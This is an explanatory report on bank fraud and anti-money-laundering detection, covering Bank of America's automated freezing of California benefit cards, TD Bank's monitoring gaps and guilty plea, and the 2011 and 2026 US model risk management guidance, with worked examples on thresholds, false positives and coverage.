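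Some impostors obtained benefits in other people's names, spent the money, and then reported the spending as theft to collect it twice. Their claims could look like those of honest victims. The bank warned that if it had to credit claimants before completing its investigations, criminals would withdraw the money at once. It also pointed out that honest cardholders could ask it to reopen a claim, and that its contract with California required only a magnetic stripe on the cards.

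These arguments justify checking claims carefully, but not rejecting them all unchecked. If the bank could not tell victims from impostors, a flag was weak evidence against any particular person. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation in September 2020 that a finding of fraud required a detailed review of each account, but it called such reviews "unmanageable" at that volume.

The reviews would probably have been expensive but possible. If each took an hour, reviewing the 150,000 rejected California claims would have taken about 160 people six months. At $50 an hour, the work would have cost $7.5 million, a thirtieth of the later fines. But many reviews would probably have taken longer, and the bank would have had to hire and train the staff during a pandemic.

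### Fines, redress and lawsuits

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and found weaknesses in its risk management and internal controls. The bank had to refund wrongly denied claims and pay a lump sum for the harm each freeze or block had caused. People with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* (2022) put the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. In October 2024, four years after the first freezes, the bank was still reviewing cases.

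The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The OCC (2026) says it ends an order when the bank has complied, when the remaining requirements are outdated, or when the agency moves them into a new order, so a termination alone does not prove full compliance. The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early, as it did with an order against U.S. Bank over similar cards (CFPB, 2025).

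More than 100,000 Californians are also suing the bank in a class action. In June 2026 the bank asked the court to break up the classes because of new evidence of benefit fraud, according to Perera's *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (2026). The bank also says it has fully repaid every class member's claim. On 18 August the judge rejected most of the bank's request to decide the case without a trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). The plaintiffs can seek punitive damages, as well as triple damages for some violations, but the ruling does not decide whether the bank acted with malice. A separate suit over Nevada's cards is also going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

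### What a better model would have fixed

Bank of America used a poor fraud flag, treated it as a finding of fraud, and gave people no quick way to challenge the result. A better model would have fixed only the first of these problems.

The filter flagged every claim about a cash machine withdrawal, whether honest or fraudulent. Its detection rate and false-positive rate were both 100%, so its precision equaled the base rate. If 40% of these claims were fraudulent, 40% of the flags were correct. A model that used the location of the withdrawal and the cardholder's usual habits could probably have separated some victims from impostors. The bank's investigators had used such information before September 2020.

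Even an excellent model would not have justified automatic denials. At 90% precision, 10,000 of every 100,000 rejected claims would still be honest. The bank would have harmed fewer people, but it would still have skipped the investigation that the law required for each claim.

A better model would also have reduced the number of people who needed help, but those it wrongly flagged would still have had to reach EDD. Cardholders were already waiting nearly two hours on average for the claims department in May and June 2020, months before the bank introduced the filter, so the filter was not the original cause of the long waits.

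### The same error rate, very different harm

Suppose two card programmes each have 10,000 honest customers and wrongly flag 0.5% of them, or 50 people. In the first, a shop declines each flagged customer's purchase and the customer pays with another card, losing about $10 in time and annoyance. In the second, the bank freezes each flagged customer's account, which receives $300 a week in benefits, for 13 weeks. The customer eventually receives the missing $3,900, but by then has lost $1,500 to late fees, interest and the cost of an eviction. The total harm is $500 in the first programme and $75,000 in the second.

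The $1,500 is illustrative, but the CFPB found that some people with frozen accounts faced late fees, eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. In his May 2021 ruling against the bank, Judge Chhabria (2021) wrote that a later payment may not make up for lost wages when low-income people are "living hand to mouth", though courts often assume that it can. Similarly, when a request to an AI model is wrongly flagged, one user can lose a few seconds and another a day's work.

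The first section's cost rule, which sets the threshold at c / (c + L), accounts for such differences if c includes the harm to customers. Suppose each response below would prevent a $1,000 loss.

| Response | Cost if the customer is honest | Act if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 13-week freeze, counting only the bank's costs | $10 | 1% |
| 13-week freeze, counting the customer's costs | $1,500 | 60% |
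| Block that the customer can lift within a day | $50 | 4.8% |

The bank should not use the long freeze if a short block would protect the same money, even when the chance of fraud is above 60%, because the freeze does more harm to honest customers.

Bank of America had to refund genuine victims of theft, while a wrong freeze mainly hurt the cardholder, so the bank had little financial reason to consider the harm to customers. Ordinary customers can switch banks, but the state had chosen Bank of America to issue the benefit cards. Californians could ask for cheques by post instead, but this did not release money already in a frozen account.

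The fines later made the bank bear some of this cost, at about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 wrongly denied claims, not counting redress. If the bank had expected to pay $1,200 for each wrong freeze, its own threshold for a $1,000 claim would have been about 55%. But the fines came almost two years after the first freezes, and in 2020 the bank could not have known how large they would be.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. If a system wrongly flags 20% of a group that makes up 1% of honest customers, and 0.3% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is only about 0.5%. The CFPB's order does not break down the errors by income, race or age. However, the rule on cash machines rejected every honest claim about a withdrawal, so it treated people differently according to how thieves had taken their money. This probably did the most harm to people who relied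 on cash.

### Reducing false positives

Banks can reduce false positives without increasing their losses from fraud, at least for card payments. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the past year. The researchers, from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, used software to generate 237 features for each payment, many describing how the card had been used before, and then trained a random forest on them.

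The model raised 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system on 1.852 million payments it had not seen, and saved €190,000, or about ten cents per payment. The benefits were similar when the bank updated each card's history only once a week, so a bank might not need to recalculate everything in real time. But the test used recorded payments, and a 2017 system may be easier to beat than a current one.

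Ant International's randomised test is stronger evidence that models can still improve, but honest customers gain little if the company keeps the number of alerts fixed. Suppose the detection rates for Ant's small merchants, 7.4% for boosted trees and 29.8% for the new model, applied to the first section's 10 million payments, of which 10,000 were fraudulent. If the company flagged 0.5% of payments, it would raise 50,000 alerts. The trees would catch 740 frauds and raise 49,260 false alarms, while the new model would catch 2,980 and raise 47,020. The new model would therefore catch four times as many frauds but raise only 4.5% fewer false alarms. To spare many more honest customers, the company would have to flag fewer payments with the new model.

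These results may not carry over to disputed benefit payments, where the cardholder could be the impostor.

### Graded responses, deadlines and appeals

In March 2021, Bank of America switched from freezes to blocks, a step towards a graded response in which stronger action requires stronger evidence. But a milder measure helps only if people can get it lifted quickly, and three of the named plaintiffs remained blocked for 18 to 33 days after the switch.

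The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) set out a more complete procedure, which the bank and the plaintiffs had drafted together. When the bank blocked an account because of the filter, it had to email the customer within one business day, if it had an email address, and send a letter within three. The notice had to explain why the account was blocked and how the customer could unblock it by proving their identity by phone or at a branch. The bank also had to staff its phone lines so that the average wait was no more than five minutes, 90% of the time.

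The injunction gave the bank 45 days to decide each claim it had to reopen, starting when the customer proved their identity. If the bank had not decided within ten business days, it had to credit the disputed amount. Delay beyond that point therefore cost the bank money instead of leaving the customer without any. Checking identity first also reduced the risk of paying impostors, though someone with convincing stolen documents might still pass.

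The bank could still freeze an account if it had evidence about that particular customer from the police or its own separate investigation. The CFPB's order later prohibited the bank from denying claims or freezing benefit accounts solely because of an automated filter, and required it to plan for future surges in claims. Banks cannot always explain their reasons in full, because US law forbids them to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report.

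Appeals can also show a bank that its filter is failing. If more than half of the appeals against one indicator succeed, the bank should stop using it for automatic decisions and review the earlier cases, including those nobody appealed. It should also check a random sample of the other rejections, because people who cannot get through on the phone never appear in the appeal figures.

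## TD Bank and the search for money laundering

Unlike Bank of America's claim filter, which flagged far too many honest people, TD Bank's monitoring system missed criminals, largely because most of the bank's payments never passed through it. In October 2024 TD, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

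Most of this section comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), and FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's additional findings.

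### From scenario to report

Large banks search for money laundering with scenarios, which are rules with thresholds. One of TD's scenarios flagged any personal account that received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers within five business days. A match creates an alert, which an analyst reviews and either closes or passes on for a fuller investigation. That investigation may end in a suspicious activity report.

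The bank must report transactions worth at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve criminal money, are designed to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. It does not have to prove a crime, and it generally has 30 days after detecting the relevant facts to file the report. A separate rule requires a report on every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, and that report must name the person who carried out the transaction.

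### The payments TD did not monitor

TD installed its monitoring system in 2008 with the vendor's standard scenarios. From about 2011, the system left out most cheques, all transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic transfers on the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments. The Justice Department gives totals for the unmonitored payments from January 2018 to April 2024, and the figures for monitored payments are calculated from its percentages.

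| | Number of payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 1.3 billion (8%) | $6.4 trillion (26%) | about $5,100 |
| Not monitored | 14.6 billion (92%) | $18.3 trillion (74%) | about $1,250 |

The $18.3 trillion is the value of the payments the bank failed to monitor. Many of those payments were low-risk, so the figure is a poor measure of how much crime the bank missed.

Some payments that TD counted as monitored had almost no chance of raising an alert. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017, and customers moved more than $75 billion through it, at an average of about $250 a payment. In 2020 TD added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged accounts that moved roughly $9,000 to $10,000 within five days. But Zelle customers could send no more than $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer had to use almost the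 whole monthly limit within five days to set off an alert. The bank expected fewer than ten such alerts a month, but still told its regulator, the OCC, that it was monitoring Zelle with scenarios.

In 2011, TD had also switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust their thresholds and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022.

### Why the scenarios stayed the same

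According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD added no scenarios and made no substantive changes to existing ones from at least 2014 until late 2022, but removed at least nine. FinCEN counts a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the freeze may have begun slightly later. Employees knew about the gaps. In 2012 they proposed scenarios for domestic ACH transfers, but an executive rejected the proposal. Others raised the problem again in 2019 and 2020.

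Managers blamed old technology, and they were partly right. A software upgrade that should have finished in October 2017 took until December 2019, and the bank paused all changes to its scenarios in the meantime. It then decided to replace the system and paused changes again. The replacement didn't start operating until August 2024.

FinCEN considers underinvestment the root cause. Senior executives expected every department to keep its annual budget flat. TD spent less on its US anti-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Any new scenario would have raised more alerts, and the bank already had too few people to review them. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. Adding all high-risk countries to the scenarios for foreign cash withdrawals would have increased the monthly number of those alerts by more than 250%, so managers allowed only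 changes that did not increase false positives. In 2021 anti-laundering managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

The bank also largely stopped testing whether its thresholds were too high. To test a threshold, analysts take cases that fall just below it, investigate them as if they had raised alerts, and count how many deserve a report. If many do, the bank should lower the threshold. From 2018 to 2022 TD ran such tests on only one of its roughly 40 scenarios, even though its executives knew that another bank had been penalised in 2018 partly for abandoning these tests.

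### The money that went through

Three laundering networks moved about $671 million through TD. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million between January 2018 and February 2021. He and his associates carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, deposited it in other people's accounts, and quickly moved it out by wire or bank cheque. Sze gave TD employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed over 500 cash reports on his transactions without naming him as the person who made them.

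A second network used shell companies that claimed to deal in jewellery and gold. It moved nearly $120 million over 13 months before the police alerted the bank, which only then filed a suspicious activity report. In the third scheme, launderers deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees helped them launder about $39 million by opening accounts and issuing dozens of cards.

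TD agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion and to accept an independent monitor for three years. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, and the OCC imposed a $450 million penalty and restricted the bank's growth, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Tell TD Bank How to Fix AML Failures*. The agencies gave credit for some of each other's penalties, so the total came to $3.1 billion, the ABA Banking Journal reports. Two former employees received prison sentences in July 2026 (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*), and the bank was still repairing its programme in December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

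### Would a better model have helped?

A model can only detect laundering in the payments it receives, so

overall detection rate = share of laundering in monitored payments × detection rate among them.

If the laundering at TD was spread in proportion to the value of payments, 26% of it was in monitored payments. A model that caught 80% of the laundering in those payments would have caught 21% of the total, and a perfect model would have caught 26%. A model that caught only 40% but covered every payment would have caught more than either. The same limit applies to a safety classifier if some requests reach the AI model unchecked.

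The real distribution was probably worse for TD than this example assumes, because launderers choose where to put their money. Sze told investigators that he had tried many financial institutions and used TD for most of his laundering because its policies were by far the most permissive.

The bank also failed to act on a problem it had detected, which neither wider coverage nor a more accurate model would have changed. An internal report in 2020 listed a supposed clothing company linked to Sze among the bank's largest cash customers, with $8 million to $20 million a quarter during a pandemic that had hurt many cash businesses. An analyst highlighted the company. According to FinCEN, the executive in charge of compliance responded only by asking for the report every quarter instead of every month.

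Other banks have failed in different parts of the process. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Bank of America grouped its alerts, gave each group a risk score, and sent investigators only the groups that scored at least 20 points. Private Banker International notes that internal analysis had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups below 20 would have led to reports. The OCC found that the bank had set inappropriate thresholds and had too few resources for investigations. These problems may be connected, since a lower threshold creates more work. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against a New York bank whose automated system closed a very high share of all alerts, including some that needed further review. Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* reports that UBS's American brokerage failed to properly monitor more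 than 61,500 foreign currency wires worth over $10.5 billion, a coverage problem like TD's.

These cases support the view that coverage, thresholds and staffing can matter more than a model's accuracy. They are a selective sample, though, because regulators can show that a bank left out a type of payment or ignored its own tests much more easily than they can prove that a bank with full coverage used a poor model.

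### Are more than 90% of alerts false?

Consultants and software companies often say that more than 90% of money-laundering alerts are false, usually without citing a study. One of the few traceable sources for such a figure is a 2018 survey of 19 financial institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. The surveyed institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of alerts led to no report.

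The survey therefore makes the claim plausible for large American banks, but it has three weaknesses. The institute wants lighter reporting rules, so it has an interest in showing that the present system is wasteful. Several alerts can contribute to one report, so the share of useful alerts was probably higher than 4%. Most importantly, an alert that leads to no report may still be correct, because the analyst may have missed the crime or lacked the information to recognise it. Conversely, some reported customers are innocent.

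When crime is rare, most of a good model's alerts can be false, as in the first section's example, so a figure of 90%, even if correct, would not show that a system is bad. TD raised too many useless alerts and too few useful ones. In 2019 a consultant told the bank that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers.

### Reports without verdicts

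Banks get labels for card fraud late, but they may never get one for a suspicious activity report. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the typical institution received a follow-up request from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. The lack of a request does not show that the customer was innocent, because law enforcement may have used the report without telling the bank, or may never have read it.

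Banks therefore usually train their models on the decisions of their own investigators. For a payment with features x, such a model estimates

P(reported | x) = P(investigated | x) × P(reported | investigated, x).

This formula does not include the chance that the payment is criminal. TD's investigators rarely saw domestic ACH transfers, so the first factor was close to zero, and a model trained on the bank's reports would have given almost all of these transfers a low score. It would have learned the gaps in the bank's monitoring along with its investigators' knowledge. When TD ran threshold tests, they had the same limitation because they counted how many cases its staff would have reported, but they did include cases that the system had not flagged.

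*Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) studied how to make better use of these imperfect labels at the Norwegian bank DNB. The model did worse when the researchers left out either the alerts that investigators had dismissed or ordinary payments that nobody had investigated. Including both helps a model learn what legitimate payments look like, but it cannot reveal crimes that investigators never recognised.

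Official figures on how often the authorities use bank reports measure different things. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020, from a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, that 72% of their investigators had used the reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that the authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. Both figures can be true, because a detective may search the database for every suspect and find it valuable even though most of the reports in it never match a case. For training a model, the share of reports with a known outcome matters more than the share of investigators who use them, and it is low by either European or American figures.

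### Why banks file so many reports

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a crime, but pays almost nothing for reporting an honest customer, because the law protects it from lawsuits over reports. Let k be the cost of preparing a report and F the expected penalty for failing to report a real crime. The bank saves money by filing whenever the probability of crime p satisfies

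p > k / F.

If a report costs $500 and the expected penalty is $100,000, the bank should file whenever the chance of crime is above 0.5%. Near that threshold, it would file about 199 reports on honest customers for each one on a criminal. Doubling the expected penalty would halve the threshold.

The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in a 2011 paper, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, the authorities cannot investigate every report, so they rely on banks to pick out the most suspicious transactions. When fines for failing to report are too high, banks report everything and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A fee would raise k, but also give a bank like TD another reason not to look for crime.

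TD's behaviour is compatible with this theory because its incentives were different when it chose which payments to monitor. An alert creates a record that investigators could later use against the bank, so filing a report is the safe choice. Payments that no scenario covers produce no alerts, and the bank spends nothing on reviewing them. A bank can therefore file too many reports on the payments it monitors while leaving most of its business unmonitored. FinCEN's penalty made those gaps in monitoring much more expensive for TD, but only after more than a decade.

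### Results from machine learning

*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, describes systems at four unnamed banks. The first, a global bank, replaced static rules with a model that uses transactions, customer profiles and past suspicious activity to score more than a billion transactions a month. The bank reported that false positives fell by 60%, that it detected two to four times as much suspicious activity, and that investigations took about half as long.

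The description closely matches HSBC, which worked with Google to build a system also called Dynamic Risk Assessment. The two companies had published very similar figures by 2023, when Google began to sell the product to other banks. These results are therefore probably two reports of the same bank's experience.

If 4% of the old system's alerts led to reports, as in the American survey, the claimed changes would raise that share to between 17% and 29%. But the HKMA does not say how the bank counted detections, whether both systems scored the same customers, or over what period. If the bank counted reports filed by its own investigators, the result also depends on whether they treated a high score from the new model as evidence. All three parties have an interest in good results, because the bank chose the system, Google sells it, and the HKMA runs a programme to encourage banks to adopt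 AI.

The other cases are just as hard to compare:

| Bank | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Regional bank | Customer risk score added to existing rules | No detection figures |
| Digital bank | Image matching when customers open accounts | 30% more mule accounts found; 25% fewer monitoring alerts |
| Large bank, business customers | Model to find shell companies and mules | 42% of customers moved from medium to high risk; 70% of these investigated; 40% had their accounts closed |

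The large bank's figures show that investigators often agreed with its model, but the bank itself decides which accounts to close, so a closure does not prove a crime. The digital bank used more independent evidence. It found the same unknown person in photographs sent by several supposed customers, and similar backgrounds, such as the same vehicle, in photographs for more than 200 accounts. A criminal would find these matches harder to explain than an unusual payment. But the bank does not say how many honest customers its system turned away.

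The HKMA reports no randomised test like the one Ant International ran for card payments. A bank could run one by assigning customers at random to the old or new system and having investigators review the alerts without knowing which system had raised them. It would also need to investigate a random sample of customers whom neither system had flagged. Even then, the test would rely on the investigators' judgement to label each case. The next section covers a 2021 statement by US regulators on how banks should manage the models in these systems.

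### Pooling data between banks

Launderers often spread money across several banks, so each bank sees only part of its route. To address this, Hong Kong's Fraud and Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce has brought together the police, the HKMA and the banks since 2017, and it shares details of suspicious accounts linked to crimes under investigation. These accounts are better labels than a bank's own reports because they come from a known crime, though an investigation may not end in a conviction. Since 2023 banks have also been able to exchange information directly through FINEST, a platform the police operate.

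The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested a broader approach with the Bank of England in Project Hertha. Its 2025 report describes an experiment with simulated data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Banks first looked for criminal accounts using their own data, then received findings from a model that analysed payments across the whole system. These findings helped them identify 12% more illicit accounts, and the improvement was 26% for patterns of crime that were new to the models.

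The simulation had correct labels for every account, which no real bank has, and its criminals behaved as programmed. The gains in practice could be smaller, or larger if real launderers use more banks than the simulated launderers did. The project's researchers described the method as a supplement to banks' own monitoring and stressed that it needs good labels and feedback.

Pooling also reduces customers' privacy. A central system can reveal where people work, what they buy and whom they support, and most of these people have done nothing wrong. Removing names protects them only partly, because a pattern of payments can identify a person. Sharing data also spreads mistakes. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can move to another, but if the first bank shares its suspicion, every bank may refuse them. The banks' agreement may then look like independent evidence, even though it comes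 from one mistake.

### Closed accounts

Banks often close a customer's account after filing one or more suspicious activity reports, but TD was very slow to do so. Until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers the bank had already decided to remove received more than $5 billion, an average of over $250,000 per account.

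Quick closure is the greater danger for an honest customer. The bank is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a report, so the customer cannot explain that, say, a large cash deposit came from selling a car. The appeals that helped some of Bank of America's benefit recipients are much less useful to someone who does not know what the bank suspects. Closure can also hinder the police, because a criminal who moves to another bank may be harder to follow. FinCEN points out in its order against TD that banks can sometimes limit the risk by monitoring an account more closely or restricting certain services instead of closing it.

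US policy has recently moved towards reducing unnecessary reports and account closures. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", the closure of accounts for political or religious reasons or because of a customer's lawful business. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a cash transaction close to the $10,000 reporting limit is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. They also said that banks don't have to document every decision not to file one. This makes it easier for a bank not to file a report when it has reviewed an alert and found an innocent explanation.

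Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reports that federal prosecutors have since subpoenaed banks for the names of customers who lost their accounts and the reasons for the closures. Wrongly closing an account may therefore carry a new legal risk for the bank. But the subpoenas may also make banks reluctant to remove customers they have good reason to suspect.

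Penalties for missing suspicious activity remain large. In October 2026 American Express was fined $350 million for failing to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. That month FinCEN also fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, of which it credited $750 million to a penalty from the OCC, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The bank admitted the violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which covers 2018 to 2025. The risk of such fines still gives banks a strong reason to file a report when they are unsure about a customer.

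## SR 11-7 and the guidance that replaced it in 2026

The failures at Bank of America and TD Bank came after US regulators had published detailed guidance on how banks should check their models. SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is a letter to bank examiners dated 4 April 2011. The details are in a longer accompanying text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

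The 2011 guidance covered fraud models, although the regulators wrote it after the 2007–2009 financial crisis and most of their examples are models for lending, investments and capital. *Model Risk Management* (2021), an OCC handbook for examiners, listed "preventing and detecting fraud and money laundering" among the ways banks use models.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. Every model has input, processing and reporting parts. In a card fraud model, the inputs are the payment and the card's history, the processing might be a set of boosted trees, and the report is the fraud score an investigator sees. Banks were supposed to check all three parts, since even well-built trees give poor scores if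 the card history is out of date.

The 2011 guidance defines model risk as the chance that a decision will do harm because the model behind it was wrong or the bank misused its output. The model may contain an error, such as a fault in the code or an unrepresentative sample of payments. The bank can also use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank that read Ant International's raw scores as probabilities would block many honest customers.

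The guidance's main principle is effective challenge, which means critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Reviewers need the right incentives, so their pay and promotion should not depend on the model's success. They also need enough technical skill to understand the model and enough influence to make others act on their findings. TD's employees knew enough to point out gaps in its monitoring but lacked the influence to get them closed.

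The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a fraud manager whose bonus depends on low losses has little reason to complain that the model blocks too many honest customers.

Validation is the formal part of this review and has three elements. In the first, an evaluation of conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions. For a fraud model, they might ask how the developers labelled payments that the bank had blocked, and whether a small change in one input changes the score sharply.

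The second element is ongoing monitoring, which checks that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. It includes testing the data feeds and code and comparing the model with others. A bank would look for concept drift at this stage. The third element is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. One form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

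### The 2021 statement on money-laundering systems

Ten years later, the regulators explained how these principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems in SR 21-8, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). They acknowledged that such models may need "quick adjustments to reflect the changing nature of criminal behavior". A bank could therefore make less important changes without revalidating the model, or validate only the part that had changed.

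The statement also allowed for two other differences from ordinary bank models. Most money-laundering models are designed to put coverage ahead of efficiency, so a bank may accept more false alerts to miss less crime. Because banks rarely learn whether a suspicious activity report was right, they may not be able to use the usual forms of outcomes analysis.

Simple tools that flag payments on a single factor, such as a cash limit, were probably not models under the 2011 definition. But the regulators described regular testing of a monitoring system's thresholds as part of prudent risk management, whether or not the bank called the system a model. TD fell far short of this because it had largely stopped such testing.

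### One fraud model from inventory to redevelopment

Suppose a large bank builds a model to screen 10 million card payments a month, with the same error rates as the example in the first section. The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of all models in use, in development or recently retired. The items below follow the 2011 guidance, and the entries are made up for illustration.

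| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Select card payments for blocking or review |
| Restrictions | Consumer credit cards only |
| Inputs | Payment details, card history, device data from a vendor |
| Output | Probability of fraud |
| People responsible | Head of card fraud (owner); separate model risk team (validation) |
| Next full validation | In 12 months |
| Known weakness | Few outcomes for payments that the bank blocked |

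The model risk team tests the model on three months of payments that the developers never used and that are old enough for customers to have reported most of the fraud. The model catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. But the vendor's device data are missing for some payments, and the model scores those too low. The team approves the model on condition that the bank keeps its old rules for payments without device data. It also requires the bank to let through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block, so that later reviews can check whether they were fraudulent.

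The bank then sets limits for each measure it will monitor. Regulators leave the numbers to the bank.

| Measure | Known after | Expected | Limit | March result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 1 day | 57,950 | 45,000 to 70,000 | 56,450 |
| Precision, from a sample of alerts | 1 week | 13.8% | At least 10% | 11.5% |
| False-positive rate | 90 days | 0.5% | At most 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Detection rate | 90 days | 80% | At least 70% | **65%** |

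In March, fraudsters start using a new method. It accounts for 2,500 of the month's 10,000 frauds, and the model catches only 20% of them. The model still catches 80% of the other 7,500, so its overall detection rate falls to 65%. The number of alerts hardly changes because most alerts are false anyway, and precision falls but stays above its limit. Only the detection rate breaches its limit, and it takes 90 days to measure, so the bank learns of the breach at the end of June. If the new method continues at the same rate for those four months, the model misses about 6,000 more frauds than expected, at a cost of $1.2 million.

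The bank could tighten the limit on precision to 12% and investigate within about a week. But precision also falls when there is less fraud, so a tighter limit would produce more false warnings. Small numbers of frauds cause false warnings too. A drop in the detection rate to 65% among 10,000 frauds cannot be chance, but at a bank with 50 frauds a month, a model with a true detection rate of 80% would fall below the 70% limit about one month in 30.

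After the breach, the bank's staff examine the missed frauds and add a temporary hand-written rule against the new method. The developers retrain the model on recent data, then run the old and new versions on the same payments. Suppose the retrained version catches 66% of the fraud, barely more than the old one. Under the 2011 guidance, such a result probably calls for further changes or a complete redesign. The developers add the age of the customer's device as an input, and the detection rate rises to 78%. Because a new input is a material change, the model risk team validates the new version before the bank adopts it.

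In 2011, the regulators advised banks to track overrides, which are cases where staff reject or alter the model's output, and to treat a high rate as a sign that the model needs work. This test needs care with fraud models because investigators in this example would clear 86% of alerts even when the model worked exactly as expected. Releasing a payment that the model gave a 10% chance of fraud does not contradict the score, so the bank should compare the override rate with the rate the scores predict.

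### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced SR 11-7. The OCC issued the same text to its banks as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the 2021 handbook and the statement on anti-money-laundering systems.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
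| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; no simple arithmetic or deterministic rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including harm to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Non-compliance | Examiners looked for deficient practices | No supervisory criticism |
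| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The regulators write that the principles still apply to statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. This includes ordinary fraud classifiers such as random forests, boosted trees and most neural networks that score payments. Generative AI produces new content such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. A system built on a commercial language model, like the one tested on Coinbase payments, would therefore fall outside the guidance.

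The guidance does not define generative AI, so banks have to decide for themselves whether some of the newest transaction models count as generative. Visa's model, for example, learns by predicting a cardholder's next transaction, much as a language model predicts the next word, but a bank would use such a model to score payments rather than to generate text.

The 2026 guidance excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would not cover Mellon's old rule of flagging any account with more than four transactions in a day, but it might cover a rule whose limit came from a statistical study of past fraud. This is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2021 handbook already distinguished models from tools that apply fixed rules, though it still called for banks to manage the risks of both.

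The promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance may matter more in practice. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices, but an examiner who finds an unvalidated fraud model before it has done any damage now has less power to insist on changes. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, citing the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

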